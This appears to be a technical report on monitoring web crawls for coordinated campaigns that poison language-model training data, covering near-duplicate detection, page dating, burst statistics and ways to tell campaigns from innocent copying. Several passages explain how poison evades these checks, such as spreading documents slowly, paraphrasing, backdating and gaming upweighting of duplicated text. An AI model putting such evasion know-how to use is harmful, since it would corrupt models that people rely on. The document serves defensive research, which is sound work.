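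A whole campaign is easier to detect than a single pair, because each page can match any of the others. Suppose all 300 printer pages contain the same 250-word block and the rest of each page is unique. For any one hash function, the smallest number on a page comes from the block about half the time. All eight numbers in a band come from the block with probability 1/256, and this happens in at least one of the 14 bands on about 5% of pages, or roughly 16 of the 300. Most of those would share a bucket with at least one other page. With 16 bands of four numbers, the share of pages rises from 5% to 64%, or about 190 pages.

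A monitor should therefore use looser bands than a deduplication pipeline, and it must also lower the threshold for the check that follows. The pipelines in SomaliWeb v1 and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* both discard candidate pairs below 0.8, which would remove every match in this example. Looser settings also produce more poor candidates. Two pages with a similarity of 0.2 are about 700 times as likely to land in the same bucket with 16 bands of 4 as with 14 bands of 8.

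This trade-off is different for deduplication, where a false match deletes a unique page and a missed match leaves an extra copy in the corpus. Developers disagree about which is worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent pipeline that accepts some false matches so that it can run quickly whenever new data arrives. The pipeline uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, then checks them by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A monitor can accept more false matches than a deduplication pipeline can, as long as it deletes nothing until someone has looked at the cluster.

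### Why a repeated comment escapes

Whole-document matching misses pages that share only a short passage. For example, if a 37-word comment is planted on two unrelated pages of 800 words each, the pages share 33 sequences out of about 1,600, which gives a similarity of 0.02. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that they match is less than one in a trillion, and no reasonable choice of bands would help much. This is why a duplicate-document filter had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. To find such a comment, a program has to compare passages.

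The simplest way to find repeated passages within documents is to treat each paragraph as its own document. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the makers of Olmo 3, reports that exact paragraph matching removed 18.7% of the paragraphs it examined. A typical repeat was the byline under every article by one author. Exact matching would also catch a comment posted word for word, if the comment was a separate paragraph. Using MinHash instead would tolerate small changes, but even a small change can greatly lower the similarity of short texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 37-word comment lowers its similarity to the original to 0.74, and changing a second lowers it to 0.53, a level at which FineWeb's settings catch 9% of pairs.

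Suffix arrays can be used to find repeated passages. A suffix array is a list of every position in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If a passage occurs on a thousand pages, its thousand starting positions are next to each other in the list, regardless of the surrounding text on each page. Katherine Lee and colleagues used suffix arrays in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) and found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus.

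The method finds only exact matches and needs a lot of memory. RefinedWeb had to load the entire dataset being deduplicated into memory, on machines with up to two tebibytes. Olmo 3 divided its corpus into more than 50 parts to run this step, which removed 14% of the remaining text. To catch planted comments, a monitor could lower Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum to 200 bytes, but it would then collect enormous numbers of cookie notices, menus and copyright lines. Most of those have been on the web for years, so first-seen dates would help separate them from new passages.

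If the developer already has a suspicious text, containment is a better measure. It is the share of one text's sequences that also occur in another. A page that carries the whole comment contains 100% of it, even though the Jaccard similarity of comment and page may be only 0.04. Developers already use containment to keep test questions out of training data. The Beam pipeline removes any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. At that threshold, an unbroken run of 20 matching tokens would be enough to find a 37-token comment. Containment cannot discover unknown texts, because the developer needs a text to search for.

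### SimHash and embeddings

SimHash, which Moses Charikar introduced in 2002, reduces a document to one fingerprint, typically 64 bits long. Each word or sequence of words in the document gets a 64-bit hash. For each of the 64 positions, SimHash adds 1 for every hash with a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every hash with a 0. The fingerprint gets a 1 in that position if the total is positive and a 0 otherwise. Changing a few words changes the sign of only a few totals, so near-duplicates have nearly identical fingerprints. Gurmeet Manku and colleagues at Google reported in 2007 that allowing up to three differing bits worked for a collection of eight billion web pages.

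A SimHash fingerprint takes only eight bytes, but the method is suited to finding lightly edited copies and is poor at finding half-rewritten ones. If two equally long documents share half their features, theory predicts that about 21 of the 64 bits will differ, compared with about 32 for unrelated documents. Raising the limit from three bits to 21 would also match a large number of unrelated pages.

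None of these methods recognises a text whose wording has changed throughout. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish books and newspapers, gives an example that does not involve poisoning. MinHash cannot match a clean transcription of a book to a scan of an older edition, because the scan's period spelling and scanning errors leave the two with too few sequences in common.

Embeddings can match documents that have similar meanings but different wording. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SemDeDup, a method that Amro Abbas and colleagues published in 2023, sorts documents into broad groups by their embeddings, then looks for very close pairs within each group. With a multilingual embedding model, the same approach could link the translated articles of the Pravda network.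 Deliberately paraphrased copies would also be harder to hide from it than from MinHash.

Embedding takes much more compute, since a neural network has to process every document, and Khan and colleagues cite this as the method's main drawback. False matches are a more serious problem for a monitor. Fifty newspapers that report the same earthquake will produce articles with very similar meanings and no common author. Embeddings are therefore more useful for a second check of a limited set of pages, such as those from domains the crawler has just discovered.

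A short time window also makes slower comparisons practical. In *NELA-PS*, Horne and Gruppi (2024) studied "pink slime" sites, which mass-produce cheap and often partisan articles posing as local news. They compared articles only within five-day windows and scored each pair by their shared words, giving rare words more weight. At their busiest, the sites published about 30,000 articles a day, which makes some 11 billion pairs per window, few enough for a computer to work through. Two weeks of new pages from Common Crawl would contain about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so monitoring the whole web still requires hashing first.

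### What it costs and how often it fails

Khan and colleagues tested several methods on collections of 50,000 scientific documents with known duplicates, which they made by running different text-extraction tools on the same articles or by cutting articles short. MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates, with fewer false matches than most of the other methods. It worked best with a similarity threshold of 0.5 and when comparing single words instead of sequences of words. These duplicates contained no deliberate changes, so the test is weak evidence of how well MinHash would detect text rewritten by an attacker. It does show that 0.8 is not always the best threshold, even for ordinary copies.

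Deduplication methods also differ in what they treat as a duplicate. *DataComp-LM* (2024) deduplicated its corpus by looking for repeated word sequences, and noted that this method and MinHash do not identify the same documents. *Zyda-2* (2024) later reported that a cluster of nearly a million documents, apparently advertisements, had remained in that corpus after both deduplication and quality filtering. Even a very large cluster may therefore still be present when training begins.

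The computing needed for deduplication has fallen quickly. On one machine, a standard MinHash program took over 37 hours and more than 200 GB of disk space to process 39 million academic papers. Khan and colleagues cut this to three hours and 11 GB with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether a value has probably occurred before. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. In one test, the system deduplicated 2.5 billion documents on eight machines in about five hours, from input files to finished corpus.

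Some of these savings come from discarding information that a monitor needs. A Bloom filter can show that a similar document has probably appeared before, but not which document, when or how many times. PUFFER keeps more information, storing the band values from each batch in separate files labelled with the batch's name. If each batch were one crawl, a developer could look up which crawl a text first appeared in, at least until the system merged the files to speed up searching. The index still doesn't store counts or record which document a value came from.

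### What a monitor should keep

Deduplication and monitoring start with the same clusters of near-duplicates, but deduplication usually discards the dates, addresses and counts that a monitor needs, whichever copy it keeps. FineWeb's pipeline keeps a random document from each cluster, and the pipeline for the Polish corpus keeps the longest.

Some recent pipelines record how many copies of a document they found, because the number helps predict quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) records the size of each cluster and later repeats some of the surviving documents up to ten times in the training data. Its quality filters removed an unusually large share of both the pages with no duplicates and the most heavily duplicated pages, so it gave the most repetition to the cluster sizes that the filters removed least. An attacker could exploit this by publishing enough copies of a text to make it look popular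 but not enough to make it look like spam. Deduplication would reduce the copies to one, but the pipeline might then repeat it in the training data.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, comes closer to what a monitor requires. Its software can keep every duplicate and label it with the number and size of its cluster. Combined with the crawler's own records, those labels would supply most of a cluster record. For each cluster, a monitor would store:

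- an identifier, and the signatures of its documents so that new arrivals can join it
- the full text of several members, to show what varies between them
- the number of distinct addresses and domains, counted separately for each crawl
- each member's address, server IP address and author account, where there is one
- each member's first-seen date and the date printed on the page
- whether the crawler had visited the domain before, and how much of it
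- which members passed the quality filters, and which one went into the training corpus

The monitor must also keep the signature and first-seen date of documents that have no duplicates yet, since any of them could be the first of 300 near-duplicates. PUFFER's index takes 128 bytes per document. Recording which document each value belongs to would roughly double that, and an address, dates and server details might add another 200 bytes. Excluding the sample texts, the total for the 38.8 billion documents that entered Olmo 3's deduplication would be about 18 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk.

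Horne and Gruppi kept every article's source and date, so they could put the copies in order and infer who had copied whom. Pink slime sites had copied 36,063 articles from genuine local newspapers and 12,447 from the Associated Press. Deduplicating the collection would have left one copy of each article, perhaps credited to the wrong site. Horne and Gruppi used publication dates, but a monitor should use first-seen dates.

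### Within one crawl or across all of them

Developers also have to decide how much of the collection to deduplicate at once. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In one old snapshot, deduplication removed up to 90% of the text and left worse text than it removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so they chose that method.

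Deduplicating each crawl separately weakens a burst but lets a page that stays online enter the corpus repeatedly. If the 300 printer pages all appear in the August crawl and the program puts them in one cluster, only one remains. But if the crawler saves the same page in ten different crawls, ten copies can enter the corpus. Zyda-2 reports evidence of this in a dataset derived from FineWeb, where the number of clusters dropped sharply above a size of about 100 documents. That size is close to the number of crawls, as one would expect if each crawl had contributed one copy.

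Processing each crawl separately also leaves a monitor without a baseline. It can show that August's crawl contains 300 similar pages, but not that earlier crawls contained two or three a month. Splitting one crawl at random causes a milder version of the same problem, because 300 pages spread over 100 parts leave an average of three in each. When Yang and colleagues processed 100 equal parts of one collection in sequence, keeping earlier parts in the index for comparison, they removed about 2% of the first part as duplicates and about 40% of the last.

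Most matches across crawls will be the same page saved again. Dolma removed 53.2% of its documents by keeping only one per web address. A monitor that counted every saved copy would mistake an old page that is crawled often for a growing campaign. It should match text across all crawls but count each address only once, on the date it was first seen. If a page's text has changed since the last crawl, the new passages need their own first-seen date.

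## Telling a burst from the normal arrival of documents

Once a program has grouped similar pages into clusters, a developer can count how many new pages each cluster receives per day. Twenty in one day might be a poisoning campaign or normal variation. To tell which, the developer needs reliable dates for the pages and a good estimate of how much the count normally varies.

### The three dates of a saved page

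Besides its printed date, a saved page has a crawl date and a first-seen date. The crawl date is when a crawler saved that copy, and the first-seen date is the earliest crawl date on record for the text.

The publisher controls the printed date. The two translations that Heppell and colleagues found backdated by 136 days were extreme cases. Across the languages other than English, 7% to 39% of posts had false dates, and the average shift was 4 to 15 days. Errors of this size would badly blur a daily count but affect a monthly count less.

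Publishers also move dates forward. A web-literacy course from Lumen Learning shows several versions of one story on a hoax site that imitated ABC News. The story's date changed from 24 March to 16 June, then to 11 September and 11 November. A monitor that relied on these dates would count the same story as new four times.

Software can also misread a correct date. htmldate's *Evaluation*, a comparison of date-reading programs by the makers of one of them, reports accuracies from 54% to 90% on 1,000 mostly German pages. Every test page had a date that a person could identify, but many web pages have none.

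The date printed on a document is more reliable when someone other than the author sets it. Wang and Feizi (2023) assume in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that attackers cannot directly set the dates of their documents, and they test their defence on HuffPost headlines. The assumption is reasonable for a newspaper or a large forum, but not for a website the attacker owns.

Some web servers also report when a page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found this "Last-Modified" date on about 17% of saved pages. Of the 7.4 million dates he compared with the time of the crawl, 53% matched it to the second and 70% were within three seconds of it. Most of these servers had probably built the page when the crawler asked for it, so the date recorded the crawler's visit. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) adds that many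 servers deliberately report recent dates to make search engines come back more often.

The crawl date is accurate, because the crawler's operator records it, but it doesn't show how old the page is. As *DatedGPT* (2026) points out, a page crawled in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. *Dated Data* (2024) found that new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of older material, including several versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

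A first-seen date has a milder form of the same weakness, and a publisher can delay it by keeping crawlers out. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated how much of the web a crawler misses by treating each crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents change. In an archive of German academic sites, crawled twice a year, each crawl captured about 51% of the pages outside a small permanent core. If each of those pages were equally likely to be captured, a new page that stayed online would have a 49% chance of being missed by the next crawl and a 24% chance of being missed by the next two, which would make its first-seen date at least a year late.

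The estimate for Common Crawl is 78% per crawl, but it applies to whole domains. A domain counts as captured if the crawler saves even one page from it, so the figure for individual pages must be lower.

Estimating a page's true date from other traces has had limited success. *Carbon Dating The Web* estimated a date for 75.9% of its test pages and found the correct date for 32.8%. A monitor should therefore count documents by first-seen date and keep the printed date as a clue. If a page is dated January but the crawler first finds it in August, after covering the site thoroughly every month, backdating is a likely explanation.

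The crawl schedule also limits how finely a developer can count. Common Crawl divides its list of addresses into 100 batches and works through them over about two weeks, so the day it saves a page depends mostly on the batch. Counts from such a crawl are therefore meaningful only for the crawl as a whole. Daily counts require a crawler that returns to sites every day. Common Crawl's *News Crawl* describes a separate, continuous crawl of news sites, which the organisation set up because its monthly schedule did not suit news.

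### When the crawler causes the burst

Crawlers change how many pages they take from a site over time. The clearest known example is the thousandfold rise in archived pages from the Pravda network's English site, and similar jumps must be common among legitimate sites that become popular.

Suppose that in July a crawler saves 1,000 new pages from an office-equipment forum, and 2 of them belong to the printer cluster. In August it saves 50,000 new pages, and 100 belong to the cluster. The count has risen fiftyfold, but the share is still 0.2%. The correction is to work out how many pages the old share would predict:

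expected count = earlier share × pages fetched now = 0.002 × 50,000 = 100

Most of the data needed to correct for the number of new pages crawled from each web host is public. Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) describes a dataset with one row for every host in every crawl, including the number of pages fetched. That count doesn't separate new pages from repeat visits. The distinction matters because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). The developer has to compare URLs across crawls to find out which pages are new.

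Dividing campaign pages by pages fetched cannot reveal a burst on a site that publishes only campaign pages, because the share is 100% in every crawl, however fast the site grows. A developer then needs to know how much the site publishes, regardless of how much the crawler saves. The developer can get this from a sitemap, as DFRLab did when it examined the Pravda site, or from a feed, which is a machine-readable list of a site's latest pages.

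The publisher writes the sitemap and can falsify its dates, but a developer who downloads it every day can record when each address first appears. Common Crawl warns that not all sitemaps are accurate, so this works only for some sites. Not every site has a working feed either. Horne and Gruppi collected articles from the feeds of pink slime sites twice a day for nearly three years, but 110 of the 1,203 sites on their original list had none.

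Website redesigns cause another kind of false burst, because they give old pages new addresses. When Common Crawl reorganised its own website in 2023, its crawler took a couple of months to work through the resulting redirects. Matching pages by text as well as address removes most of these false arrivals, if an earlier crawl saved the text.

### A baseline for independent arrivals

With corrected counts, the developer can ask how surprising a given day is. The simplest baseline is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. If a cluster receives m documents a day on average, the probability of exactly k is:

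P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If a cluster that averages 2 documents a day suddenly receives 20, the formula gives a probability of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ for exactly 20. Adding the probabilities of 21, 22 and so on brings the total to about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 6 chances in 100 trillion, so by this test the burst is very unlikely to be an accident.

Documents do not arrive independently. One event prompts many articles, one forum post draws many replies, and one editor may publish a week's work at once. The effect is large in Horne and Gruppi's comparison set of genuine local newspapers, which holds 2,193,331 articles from May 2021 to December 2023, or about 2,250 a day. If daily counts followed a Poisson distribution, the variance would equal the mean, so the standard deviation would be √2,250, or about 47, and nearly every day would have between 2,110 and 2,390 articles. The actual range was roughly 1,500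 to 3,500, with some days outside it. For the pink slime sites, the range was 1,000 to 30,000 articles a day.

Some of the variation in how many documents arrive each day is predictable. Newspapers publish less at weekends, so a monitor should compare Sundays with other Sundays and holidays with other holidays. The rest of the variation comes from documents arriving in clumps, and the baseline has to allow for that too.

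### A baseline for clumped arrivals

The negative binomial distribution is the usual choice for clumped counts. It treats the average rate itself as something that varies at random, so that a cluster has quiet days and busy days. It needs one more number, r, which sets how strong the clumping is:

variance = m + m²/r

P(k) = Γ(k + r) / (k! × Γ(r)) × (r/(r + m))^r × (m/(r + m))^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The distribution is almost the same as the Poisson when r is very large, but when r is small, most days are quiet and a few are very busy.

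Suppose a cluster averages 2 documents a day with a variance of 12. Under a negative binomial model, 12 = 2 + 4/r, so r is 0.4. The chance of 20 or more documents in a day is then about 0.5%, or roughly one day in 200, even without a poisoning campaign. That is nearly 100 billion times the probability under a Poisson model with the same average.

A monitor that checks 10 million clusters every day for a year runs this test 3.65 billion times. The table's figures are calculated as if every cluster behaved like the one in the example. Most real clusters would be quieter, but the comparison still holds.

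| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per day | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 12 |
| Days with no documents | 14% | 49% |
| Chance of 20 or more in a day | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.5% |
| False alarms a year if 20 triggers an alarm | 0.0002 | 18 million |
| Count needed to keep false alarms to about ten a day | 13 | 64 |

The last row shows how many false alarms result from using the wrong model. A developer who relied on the Poisson figures would set the alarm at 13 documents and expect about two false alarms a day. If arrivals were clumped, the developer would get about 220,000 a day.

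Statisticians call this the problem of multiple testing. A crude solution is to require a much smaller probability for every cluster, which is where the 64 came from. A more flexible one, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the share of alarms that are false. The monitor sorts the day's clusters by probability, lowest first. To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, it finds the largest i for which the i-th probability is at most 0.1 × i / 10,000,000, then flags the first i clusters. It could flag a single cluster on its own only if the probability were at most one in 100 million, but if a hundred clusters stood out, the limit for the hundredth would be one in a million.

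This procedure still needs correct probabilities, which are hardest to get right for extreme counts. With r at 0.4, the negative binomial gives the original printer burst, 300 pages in a month instead of two or three, a probability of less than one in 10²⁰. That is far too low, because companies often send out press releases through commercial services, which can put 300 copies online in an afternoon. For counts this extreme, a developer can replace the formula's estimate with the frequency of equally large jumps in earlier crawls, among clusters of a similar size and age.

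The same records help with clusters that have no history. A newly written campaign may match nothing already on the web, so its cluster has no baseline of its own, and any count would look like a burst. It makes more sense to compare the cluster with other new ones. If only a few in a million reach 300 addresses within their first month, one that does is worth checking.

### Small rises that last

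An alarm set at 64 documents a day would never notice a cluster that rose from two a day to five and stayed there. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for this case, because it adds up small excesses over many days. DIDSR's *Methods*, documentation from a research division of the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the calculation for increases in this form:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − m − K)

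In this formula, x is today's count, m is the baseline, and K is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The statistics program JMP sets K by default to half the rise that the user wants to detect. For a baseline of 2 and a rise of 2, K is 1, so each day adds its count minus 3, and the total never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, which SAS's *XCHART Statement* calls the decision interval. With a limit of 10, nine days might look like this:

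| Day | New documents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 12 |

The rise begins on day 4 and the alarm comes on day 9, although no day has more than six documents. In the clumped example, 11% of ordinary days have six or more.

Clumping also causes false alarms in CUSUM. A single day with 14 documents is enough to exceed the limit, and with a variance of 12 this happens about once every eight weeks in each cluster. The developer can raise the limit, which delays detection, or cap how many documents one day can add to the total and rely on the daily test to catch large jumps. Neither change would help against an attacker who spread 250 documents over a year, because that adds only 0.7 a day, which is less than K, so the total would keep falling back to zero.

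### Finding when a burst began and ended

An investigator who has found a suspicious cluster will want to know exactly when the activity started and stopped, perhaps to compare those times with the domains' registration dates. Jon Kleinberg introduced a method for this in 2002. In its simplest version, a cluster is always in one of two states, normal or burst, and documents arrive faster in the burst state. The method uses the gaps between documents to find the sequence of states that best explains them.

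Suppose the normal rate is 2 documents a day and the burst rate is 10. For a gap of x days between two documents, the evidence in favour of the burst state is:

ln(10/2) − (10 − 2) × x

A gap of 72 minutes, or 0.05 days, scores +1.2. A gap of about five hours scores zero, and longer gaps count against a burst. The program applies a penalty to each change of state so that it doesn't switch back and forth constantly. If the chance of a change after any document is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is ln(999), or 6.9. Five 72-minute gaps in a row score 6.0, which isn't enough to justify a switch. Six score 7.3, so the program marks the start of a burst.

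The penalty also keeps the program from splitting one burst into several. If the publisher stops for ten hours overnight, the gap scores −1.7, but leaving the burst state and returning in the morning would incur a penalty of 13.8, so the program treats both days as one burst. Binder's *Package {bursts}* describes free software that makes the same trade-off and can also find shorter, more intense bursts within longer ones.

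One version of Kleinberg's model requires the time of each arrival, which a monthly crawl cannot provide. Another handles documents that come in batches, using the share of each batch that belongs to the topic, so treating each crawl as a batch corrects for crawl size. Both versions assume that documents normally arrive independently, so they will flag news coverage of an earthquake as readily as a poisoning campaign, and are better for describing a burst than for deciding whether it is suspicious.

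### When the length of the burst is unknown

A test on daily counts works best for a burst that lasts a day, and a test on monthly counts for one that lasts a month. Attackers don't announce their schedule. Scan statistics deal with this by trying windows of many lengths and positions and keeping the most surprising one. Epidemiologists use them to look for outbreaks of disease. A common score for a window that contains c documents, where the baseline predicts e, is:

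c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

If the cluster that normally receives 2 documents a day receives 90 in a month, with 35 of them in one week and 8 of those on one day, the day scores 5.1, the week 11.1 and the month 6.5. A monitor that counted only by day or by month would find weaker evidence of a burst than one that counted by week.

Scanning hundreds of windows makes a high score more likely to occur by chance, so an ordinary probability table would exaggerate its significance. The usual solution is to simulate thousands of artificial histories from the baseline, scan each in the same way, and record its highest score. If 30 of 10,000 artificial histories score above the real history's 11.1, the probability of a score that high arising by chance is about 0.3%. The simulation has to include realistic clumping, or it will repeat the error of the Poisson test.

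### Moving and fixed baselines

All of these methods compare the current rate of arrivals with a baseline, and the developer has to choose which past period to use for that baseline. Many monitoring systems use a moving average, such as the mean of the previous 30 days. A moving average adjusts as the web grows and people's interests change, but it also rises during a poisoning campaign, which makes the campaign harder to detect.

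Suppose a cluster has always received 2 documents a day, and someone starts publishing enough to bring it to 20 a day, permanently. Each day of the flood replaces a normal day in the average and raises it by 0.6:

| Day of the flood | Mean of the previous 30 days | Today's count compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 times |
| 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 times |
| 16 | 11.0 | 1.8 times |
| 31 | 20.0 | equal |

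A rule that flagged anything above three times the average would raise an alarm for the first eight days of a steady flood, then stop as the flood raised the average. After a month the flood would count as normal. The high average would also hide a second burst for weeks after the flood ended. The Pravda network publishes in this steady way.

A monitor needs both a moving baseline, which catches sudden changes, and a fixed one, which catches changes that have lasted long enough to look normal. If the monitor compares each day with, say, the cluster's average for 2025, a flood at ten times that average remains at ten times for as long as it lasts. The fixed baseline can't replace the moving one because it slowly goes out of date, as a printer that sells well will attract more honest reviews every year. The developer should update the fixed baseline only after someone has looked at the new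 documents, because an attacker could otherwise raise it on purpose.

### Where researchers have measured burst detection

Fake reviews are a similar problem because they are often short texts from throwaway accounts, and researchers have tested burst detection on them for over a decade. In *Review Spam Detection via Temporal Pattern Discovery* (2012), Sihong Xie and colleagues studied a website for rating online shops. More than 90% of its reviewers had written only one review, so they had no history that could help identify fakes. The method instead looked for periods in which the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of one-time reviewers all changed together. In a small sample of shops, human judges also suspected about 61% of those the method flagged, and it found about 76% of the shops the judges suspected. The judges could also have been wrong, since nobody knew for certain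 which reviews were fake.

A product can also receive a burst of reviews because it has suddenly become popular. Geli Fei and colleagues allowed for this in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (2013), a study of Amazon reviews. They used bursts to choose which reviewers to examine, then judged those reviewers by their behaviour and their links to each other. This worked better than the simpler methods they compared it with, both in an automatic test and according to human experts.

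SynchroTrap, which Qiang Cao and colleagues described in 2014, groups social network accounts that repeatedly do the same things at around the same time over a sustained period. Such repeated coordination is much harder to explain innocently than one busy day. On Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns within a month.

These results may not hold for a web corpus. A social network records which account took each action and when, to the second, while a developer working from a crawl has late and uneven dates and often no account names. Suspicious cases are also much rarer among web pages than in a sample of shops with doubtful reviews, so the same error rate would produce far more false alarms for each campaign found.

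*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) reports an experiment on retrieval systems, which fetch documents to help a chatbot answer. Attackers planted coordinated documents against 300 targets while honest users uploaded documents on 300 new topics. The best detector that used only the incoming documents caught 4.2% of the attacks. A detector that also used people's searches caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A training pipeline has no search data, and even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 100,000 false alarms across 10 million clusters.

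### No published test on training data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested burst detection on a language model's training corpus. The closest work includes a study by Wang and Feizi, who used the dates of 191,939 headlines to measure how well a training method withstands poison but did not try to detect it. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) describes a timing check for retrieval systems but does not evaluate it, because that would require monitoring a system over a long period. The check would look for sudden spikes in how often the system retrieves a previously dormant document, so it would detect poison when it is retrieved rather than when it is added.

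A researcher could run the missing test on Common Crawl's existing archive by planting artificial campaigns in copies of old crawls. The campaigns would vary in number of documents, amount of shared text and duration, and the people who set the thresholds would not know where they were. The most useful result would be the share of campaigns the monitor finds while raising few enough alarms for people to check, such as ten a day. People would also need to check a sample of the alarms that don't match a planted campaign, since real crawls may already contain campaigns that nobody has noticed.

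## Telling a coordinated campaign from innocent copying

A burst test flags clusters that grow abnormally fast, but most of them will be harmless, because news agencies, companies and software projects send the same text to many websites every day. To find the few hostile clusters, a developer has to work out who published the documents and whether those publishers are connected.

### Harmless bursts

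Press releases look most like a poisoning campaign, because a company writes one flattering text about its own product and pays a service to spread it. The page for a press release by Nota (2025) on one such service, EIN Presswire, lists the service's total volume as 1,535 releases in 24 hours and 447,932 in a year. If only 1% of a day's releases reached 100 sites each, this one service would cause about 15 large bursts a day.

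News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) supply the same article to many newspapers at once. Other common causes are:

- Mirrors, which are complete copies of a website or manual on another host. A new mirror can add thousands of documents in a single crawl.
- Licence texts and legal notices. When a privacy law changes, thousands of sites may update the same paragraph in the same week.
- Shop pages that a program fills in from one template, so that only the product's name, size and colour differ.
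- Breaking news, when many outlets print the same official statement in full.

A developer can quickly dismiss many bursts of innocent copying. Mirrors and licences mostly repeat text that an earlier crawl already saved, and templated shop pages usually sit on one domain. Press releases and news stories are harder to dismiss because the text is new and appears on different sites.

Copying is routine among news sites. In *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, Horne and Adalı (2018) searched more than 54,000 articles from 92 sources for near-verbatim copies published within the same two weeks. Over about three months, 67 of the 92 sources had copied at least one article or had one copied. They found three kinds of copying. Some sites credited the original publisher, some carried the same author's article without mentioning the other sites, and some, the least common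 kind, gave no credit at all. A companion paper, *Sampling the News Producers* (Horne, Khedr and Adalı, 2018), reports that most of the near-identical articles had the same author on different sites.

Even heavy copying can be legitimate. The site True Pundit republished 160 articles from The Daily Caller, which lets eligible publishers use its work for free. A monitor that compared only headlines would miss many copies, since Horne and Adalı found that about 59% of copies had a noticeably different headline. They deliberately included hoax and satire sites among their 92 sources, so the figures may not hold for news sites in general.

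### Websites that copy for advertising money

AI content farms are websites that publish large amounts of machine-written text with little human supervision, usually to earn money from advertisements. NewsGuard's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists these sites. A site is included only if AI produces a substantial part of its content, nobody supervises that content properly, readers could mistake it for the work of journalists, and the site does not disclose its use of AI.

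In March 2026 NewsGuard and Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, counted 3,006 such sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier. They estimated growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a count of 3,749 by July. That is about 185 more a month, well below the earlier rate, although the July figure may already have been out of date.

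Jordaan's article is mainly about Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who has found 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. His count is much higher, probably because he uses looser criteria and looks more closely at one language. He attributes more than 75% of the sites to fewer than 300 operators, about 100 of whom run more than 20 sites each.

This concentration makes content farms the hardest false alarms to recognize. A farm can quickly publish similar articles on many sites with one owner, which is the pattern a monitor looks for. AdExchanger's *AI Slop Sites Are On The Rise* describes more than 2,100 AI-generated recipe sites that imitate popular recipes and invent their authors. The owners are deceiving readers, but there is no sign that they want to change a language model's outputs.

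Some content farms have political aims. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that 358 of the 3,006 sites, or about 12%, belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers. A developer may also want to remove the other 88% because their text is poor, but should record that as a decision about quality, so that ordinary spam doesn't make up most of the record of suspected attacks.

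### Signs of a common origin

The evidence that connects websites comes from registration records, servers, page code and the articles themselves. All of it can mislead.

Bulk registration is a strong sign that websites share an owner, but only weak evidence of bad intent. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 websites that promoted candidates, mostly Democrats, before the US midterm elections. All 37 were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Unrelated people are unlikely to do this by chance, but one honest publisher might. Nota, for example, announced eleven county news sites at once under its own name.

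An old domain does not prove innocence. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated a company that bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. A monitor should detect when an old site abruptly changes its subject, output or authors, and then stop relying on the site's earlier reputation.

Shared hosting can be a sign of coordination. Horne and Gruppi found that the 1,072 pink slime sites in their collection used just 16 IP addresses, and that five of these served the 967 sites of the largest network. But a cheap hosting company may put thousands of unrelated customers on one server. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) looked for large groups of hosts with similar network properties, and manual checks traced all but two of the groups to ordinary services such as shared hosting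 and online marketplaces.

The number of other sites at an address helps to separate these cases. If an address serves 60 domains and all 60 carry the printer article, the connection is strong. If it serves 500,000 domains, the 60 that carry the article may be unrelated sites that use the same cheap hosting service.

**Analytics and advertising codes.** Many pages contain a code that credits visits or advertising income to an account, so two sites with the same code probably have the same manager. Manach checks for shared advertising codes and for other domains with the same registered owner. DecryptAds, the company that found the recipe sites, used the public files in which websites and advertising companies list who may sell their advertising space. A shared code can belong to an agency that manages many clients' sites. The codes are in a page's HTML, so a developer who keeps only the extracted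 text will lose them.

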